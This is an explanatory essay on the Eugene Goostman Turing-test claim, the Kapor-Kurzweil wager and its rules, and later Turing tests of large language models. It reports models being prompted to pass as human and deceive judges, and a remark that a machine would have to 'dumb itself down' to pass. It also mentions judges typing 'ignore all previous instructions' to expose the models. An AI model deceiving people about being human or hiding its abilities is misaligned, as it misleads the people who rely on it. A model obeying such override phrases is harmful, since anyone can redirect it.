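In the press release, Warwick said the milestone would "go down in history as one of the most exciting", but three days later he wrote, "We should not overstate the results." Veselov was more modest still. In comments that Aaronson passed on, he said the conditions of the contest had made it simpler, and he described the affair as "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

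### What a pass would mean

"Of course the Turing Test hasn't been passed," said Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London. His reason was that "We are still a very long way from achieving human-level AI." This follows only if a machine needs human-level intelligence to pass, a premise he left unstated.

Warwick and Shah devoted much of a paper to attacking that premise. They agreed that Eugene had nothing like human intelligence but held that it had passed, so they concluded that passing doesn't require such intelligence and shows only an ability to communicate. They joked that if Shanahan was right, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil was also right that human-level AI leads to machines beyond human control, society should lock up chatbot developers before they ended the human race.

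They also had a more serious argument. A silent machine can score, as Cleverbot did, so one might even pass while switched off, and nobody would credit a switched-off computer with intelligence. This shows that a pass under the organisers' rules proves very little, but it is an odd defence of those rules. Turing meant the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, and a test that an unplugged machine could pass is a poor replacement. Silence would be a much worse strategy if judges had to choose between the two players.

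Shanahan and the organisers, Warwick and Shah, agree about what Eugene could do but disagree about what "the Turing test" means. Warwick and Shah mean an event with a fixed length and a numerical pass mark, which Eugene reached. Shanahan means a much longer examination that would reveal whether a machine has general intelligence, and Eugene obviously couldn't pass it. Each side's conclusion follows from its definition. Turing's text supports Warwick and Shah in one respect, since he did not claim that a winning machine would have a mind like ours. But he did offer success in the game as a criterion for thinking, and Warwick and Shah can't use the fame of that idea to promote a test that they say doesn't show whether a machine thinks.

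The philosopher Alva Noë defended the result in WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014). He compared the critics to football fans who feel that the worse team has won on penalties. He argued that Turing wanted a clear question that people could settle, not a reliable detector of thought, and that more than 30 per cent of the judges had failed to spot the imitator. Noë still called such programs a "mindless bag of tricks", but he found it instructive that tricks were enough. Gent valued the result mainly as a warning that computers were getting good at fooling people, and as an occasion to celebrate the rest of AI. Glance quotes Eugene's developers as saying that Turing's test was "no more than a joke" and had little or nothing to do with whether machines can think.

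### Tests to replace Turing's

Marcus thought the event had measured gullibility, and within days he proposed a different test. A program would watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character in *Breaking Bad* considers having somebody killed. Jokes and changes of subject would not help, because the program would have to keep track of people's motives.

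The computer scientist Francesca Rossi read the proposal and offered to help. She and Marcus recruited the roboticist Manuela Veloso, and in January 2015 they brought about fifty researchers together in Austin, Texas. *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus's article in Scientific American, describes how the organisers gave up looking for one successor to the Turing test and planned a competition with several events, reasoning that no single test measures intelligence, just as none measures athletic ability. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) introduced the proposals, which included school science exams and a contest in which a robot builds something from a bag of parts.

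The best-developed alternative test was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque devised and worked on with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It uses sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two things. In Terry Winograd's original example, the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so a system needs to know something about councils and protests to tell who "they" are. It also has to choose an answer, which Eugene could always avoid doing.

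Four systems entered a contest of 60 questions in 2016, and the best got 58 per cent right. The researchers had set the pass mark at 90 per cent. By 2019, language models with extra training on such problems were scoring above that mark, and Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus later co-wrote a paper declaring the challenge defeated. Results on the school exams improved similarly. A program called Aristo, which had averaged 75 per cent on multiple-choice science questions for fourth-graders, scored above 90 per cent on those for eighth-graders in 2019. Neither result ended the argument about whether machines understand what they read.

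Nobody has fully built Marcus's own test. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, written a little over a decade after the Eugene Goostman claim, Marcus estimated that it would cost $25 million to $50 million. Its makers would have to keep writing new questions, because reviews and analyses of a popular programme appear online within hours and a system could use those instead of the programme itself. He bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance. Models have improved a good deal since then, and the bet can't be settled directly without the test.

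## The Kapor-Kurzweil wager and its stricter test

Twelve years before the Royal Society event, Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, predicted that none would, while Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet that one would. The bet was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public register of long-term wagers. The two men spent months agreeing on what would count as a pass.

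Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly set up Long Bets to make people accountable for their predictions, according to *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) in Wired. The odds are always even, and the bettors never get their money back. Long Bets invests the stakes until the wager ends, keeps half of the growth for its costs and gives the rest to the winner's charity. Wired listed a stake of $10,000, while *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) lists $20,000, so the lower figure is probably one man's share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation receives the money if Kapor wins, and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, considers the scheme "dysfunctional" as a prediction market and not much good at raising money for charity. But it made both men publish their arguments and rules.

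Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies, senses and emotions. Most of this knowledge is tacit and never written down, so a computer could not learn it by reading. A smart judge who asked about human experience would therefore expose the computer.

Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and match the brain's before 2020. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 operations per second (10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 operations). He thought the software would come from studying the brain region by region and copying its methods, and that the machine could then educate itself by reading all of human literature and millions of websites. He also claimed that no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence.

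### The rules

Kurzweil wrote the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Turing had left most of the details open, so the two men had to define even "human" and "computer". Under their rules, a human may not have neural implants or other machine aids to intelligence, or genetic enhancement beyond the human level of 2001. A computer may simulate biological neurons but may not contain any.

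A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or send someone, and together they choose a third member with a "middle ground" position. The committee appoints three judges and three hidden humans, called foils. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the three foils and one computer by typed messages for two hours each, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours overall. All four candidates try to seem as human as possible and may invent a life story.

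The computer has to pass two tests. In the first, each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must label the computer human. In the second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, which is the middle one of its three, must be at least equal to the median rank of two of the three hidden humans. Suppose the judges rank the candidates like this:

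| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Human A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Human B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Human C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The computer ties with B and C, so it passes, even though Judge 3 put it last and all three judges ranked A above it. If Judge 2 had swapped the computer and B, the computer's median would have been 1 and it would have failed.

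The ranking test is probably harder to pass, because a judge can label all four candidates human but still has to rank one of them last. If each judge labels only the last-placed candidate a machine, any computer that passes the ranking test also passes the labelling test, since a computer ranked last by two judges cannot pass the ranking test. Even a computer that the judges could not tell from the humans would often fail the ranking test. If they ranked the four candidates at random, it would pass 9 times in 16, or 56 per cent.

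This makes it important that Kapor and Kurzweil did not specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass. A computer with a 56 per cent chance in each trial would pass at least one of three 92 per cent of the time, at least two 59 per cent of the time, and all three only 18 per cent of the time. The committee would presumably have to settle the number when it writes the detailed procedures. Because each side has one member on the committee, the third member could well cast the deciding vote.

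Kurzweil, any committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before the final one in 2029. If Kurzweil or a committee member calls one, that person must find the money for it, and the foundation does not have to run more than two of these early sessions. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes at any time before the end of 2029, so he could still win after an early failure, though he would lose money and face some embarrassment.

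### Eugene Goostman under these rules

The 2014 event was far less demanding:

| | Royal Society, 2014 | The wager |
|---|---|---|
| Players | One program and one hidden human | One computer and three hidden humans |
| Time | Five minutes, shared between both players | Two hours with each player |
| Judges | 30, each meeting Eugene once | Three per trial |
| Verdict | "Human", "machine" or "unsure" | Human or machine, then a ranking |
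| Pass | More than 30 per cent of judges fail to call the program a machine | Two of three judges call the computer human, and its median rank at least equals that of two humans |

A judge in the wager has about 48 times as long with each player as a judge in Eugene's test had. The wager also doesn't allow "unsure" verdicts, which gave Eugene four of its ten points.

If Eugene could have kept up its five-minute score for two hours, its chance of fooling at least two of three judges would have been 7/27, or 26 per cent, at its official rate of one in three, and 10 per cent at one in five, the share of judges who actually called it human. These figures come from the formula 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which assumes that the program fools each judge independently with probability p. Eugene would also have had to pass the ranking test.

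### Why Kurzweil did not claim the money

People around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet after the University of Reading's announcement. He replied in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014) that the congratulations were premature. Warwick had described the conversations as unrestricted, but Kurzweil thought pretending to be a 13-year-old with imperfect English was "effectively a restriction". He added that a program has a good chance of fooling naive judges in five minutes.

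He also published his own conversation with Eugene. It could add two and two, but when he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he put in two and then two more, it replied, "I can't tell you the exact number, I forgot it." It gave the same answer to a later question about marbles in boxes. He told it that he lived in the capital of the United States, but it later said twice that he still hadn't told it where he lived. When he pointed this out, it said he had lost his memory.

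Kurzweil knew he was talking to a program, so the conversation, like Aaronson's, was not a Turing test. But it shows why two hours would matter, since a program can get through about five exchanges, as at the Royal Society, without repeating itself or needing to remember much.

His objection to the persona is harder to reconcile with his own rules, which allow every candidate to invent a life story and don't exclude children or foreigners. The committee could perhaps ban such a character as cheating. Otherwise, the wager's safeguards against it are the length of the interviews and the ranking, in which Goostman would have to seem at least as human as two of the three real people.

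In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil had predicted a period of premature claims that "knowledgeable observers, probably including myself" would debunk. He also thought a machine would pass long before most people agreed that one had. His refusal to accept the Goostman claim carries some weight because accepting it would have suited him, although Kapor would hardly have agreed.

The Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the test had been rigorous enough to settle the bet. Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which stands to receive the money if he wins, also considered the bet open. Knibbs reported in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet* that its spokesman, Dave Maass, told the Daily Dot it might be a good time for Kapor and Kurzweil to hold their own competition.

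### Large language models take the test

The next serious candidates were large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of writing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full account of the UC San Diego experiments that made news in 2025. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then had to pick exactly one as the human, with no "unsure" option. A typical game had eight messages.

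Some models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, with some background information about the game. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges chose the program as the human.

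| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The 30 per cent mark is low. A program that fooled judges 23 per cent of the time, as ELIZA did, would have about a one in seven chance of scoring ten or more out of thirty and so passing by the 2014 rule. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

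To meet Turing's prediction, a program has to win at least 30 per cent of its games. With the persona, both models did so easily in both groups. Without it, they still did so overall but fell just short with the undergraduates. This is much better evidence than the 2014 event that machines have reached the level Turing described, because the judges had to choose between the two players and the researchers analysed 1,023 games. His forecast was still wrong about the date and the storage. The models arrived about a quarter of a century late, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Even at one binary digit each, they would take up 405 times the storage he expected.

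Marcus objected that the result still depends on tricks, since the models had to be coached to sound like a slangy introvert and ChatGPT lost to ELIZA without that coaching. The ELIZA comparison is weak evidence because GPT-4o's two-point deficit is well within chance, and GPT-4.5 without the persona did better than ELIZA, though not by a statistically significant margin in either group. The persona clearly mattered, but Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that to win half of its games a model must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. That is a good answer to the charge that tricks explain everything, but it does not show that the models have human-level intelligence, and the researchers prefer to call the test a test of humanlikeness.

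Kapor expected a computer to give itself away on human experience, but the researchers found that questions about it were among the judges' least effective at exposing the models. They suggest this is because people have written so much about experiences such as falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Much of what Kapor considered tacit may have been written down, or at least enough of it for a short chat. Kurzweil was right that machines could learn a great deal from reading, but these models came from training on text, not from the brain scans he was counting on.

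However, Kapor had in mind a cleverer judge with more time. Most of the judges in San Diego made small talk, and only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions, and a judge with two hours could try all these methods. It is unclear whether the methods themselves work or whether better judges happened to use them.

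### Fifteen minutes and two hours

To find out whether more time would help judges, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each with 205 people from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Tripling the time did not enable judges to catch the language models, although it may have made ELIZA easier to spot.

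At GPT-5's rate, a computer would fool at least two of three independent judges 63 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent at Eugene's official rate. These figures are only a rough guide to the wager, because the judges in San Diego compared a model with one person at a time, whereas the wager's judges would compare it with three people and rank all four. They would also have two hours with each candidate, about sixteen times as long per candidate as in the fifteen-minute games. The researchers list tests of an hour or several hours as future work, and suggest recruiting experts as judges and paying people to get the answer right.

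Kurzweil wants a demanding judge too. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described a test lasting several hours, with a judge who knows what computers can and cannot do and would check abilities such as common-sense reasoning. The wager's rules do not require this expertise and leave the choice of judges to the committee. That choice could affect the outcome as much as the length of the interviews.

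### Where the wager stands

None of these experiments could settle the bet, because the computer has to pass in a session that the wager's committee organises. Nobody appears to have called such a session by late 2026, and the wager's page on Long Bets lists no result.

In a March 2025 interview, transcribed in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Kurzweil noted that some people thought language models could already pass the Turing test. He had expected about five years of such claims before everybody agreed, and he thought this period had begun. He thought the models were still weak at keeping up a consistent personality. He also agreed that a machine would have to "dumb itself down" to pass, since nobody would mistake it for a person if it did four days' work in 40 seconds. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató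 szerint* reported that he stood by his forecast of about 2029.

Forecasters mostly favoured Kurzweil in the second half of 2025, but by very different margins. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question about this wager, stood at 85 per cent in September, with 524 participants. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 per cent in July. *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two similar markets at 52 and 55 per cent in November.

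Part of the difference may come from what people were betting on. The 60 per cent market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so its traders must also consider whether the committee will meet, agree on the missing rules and hold the test in time. Metaculus also asked when an AI would first pass a long test with informed judges trying to expose it. The median answer was April 2029, less than nine months before the wager ends.
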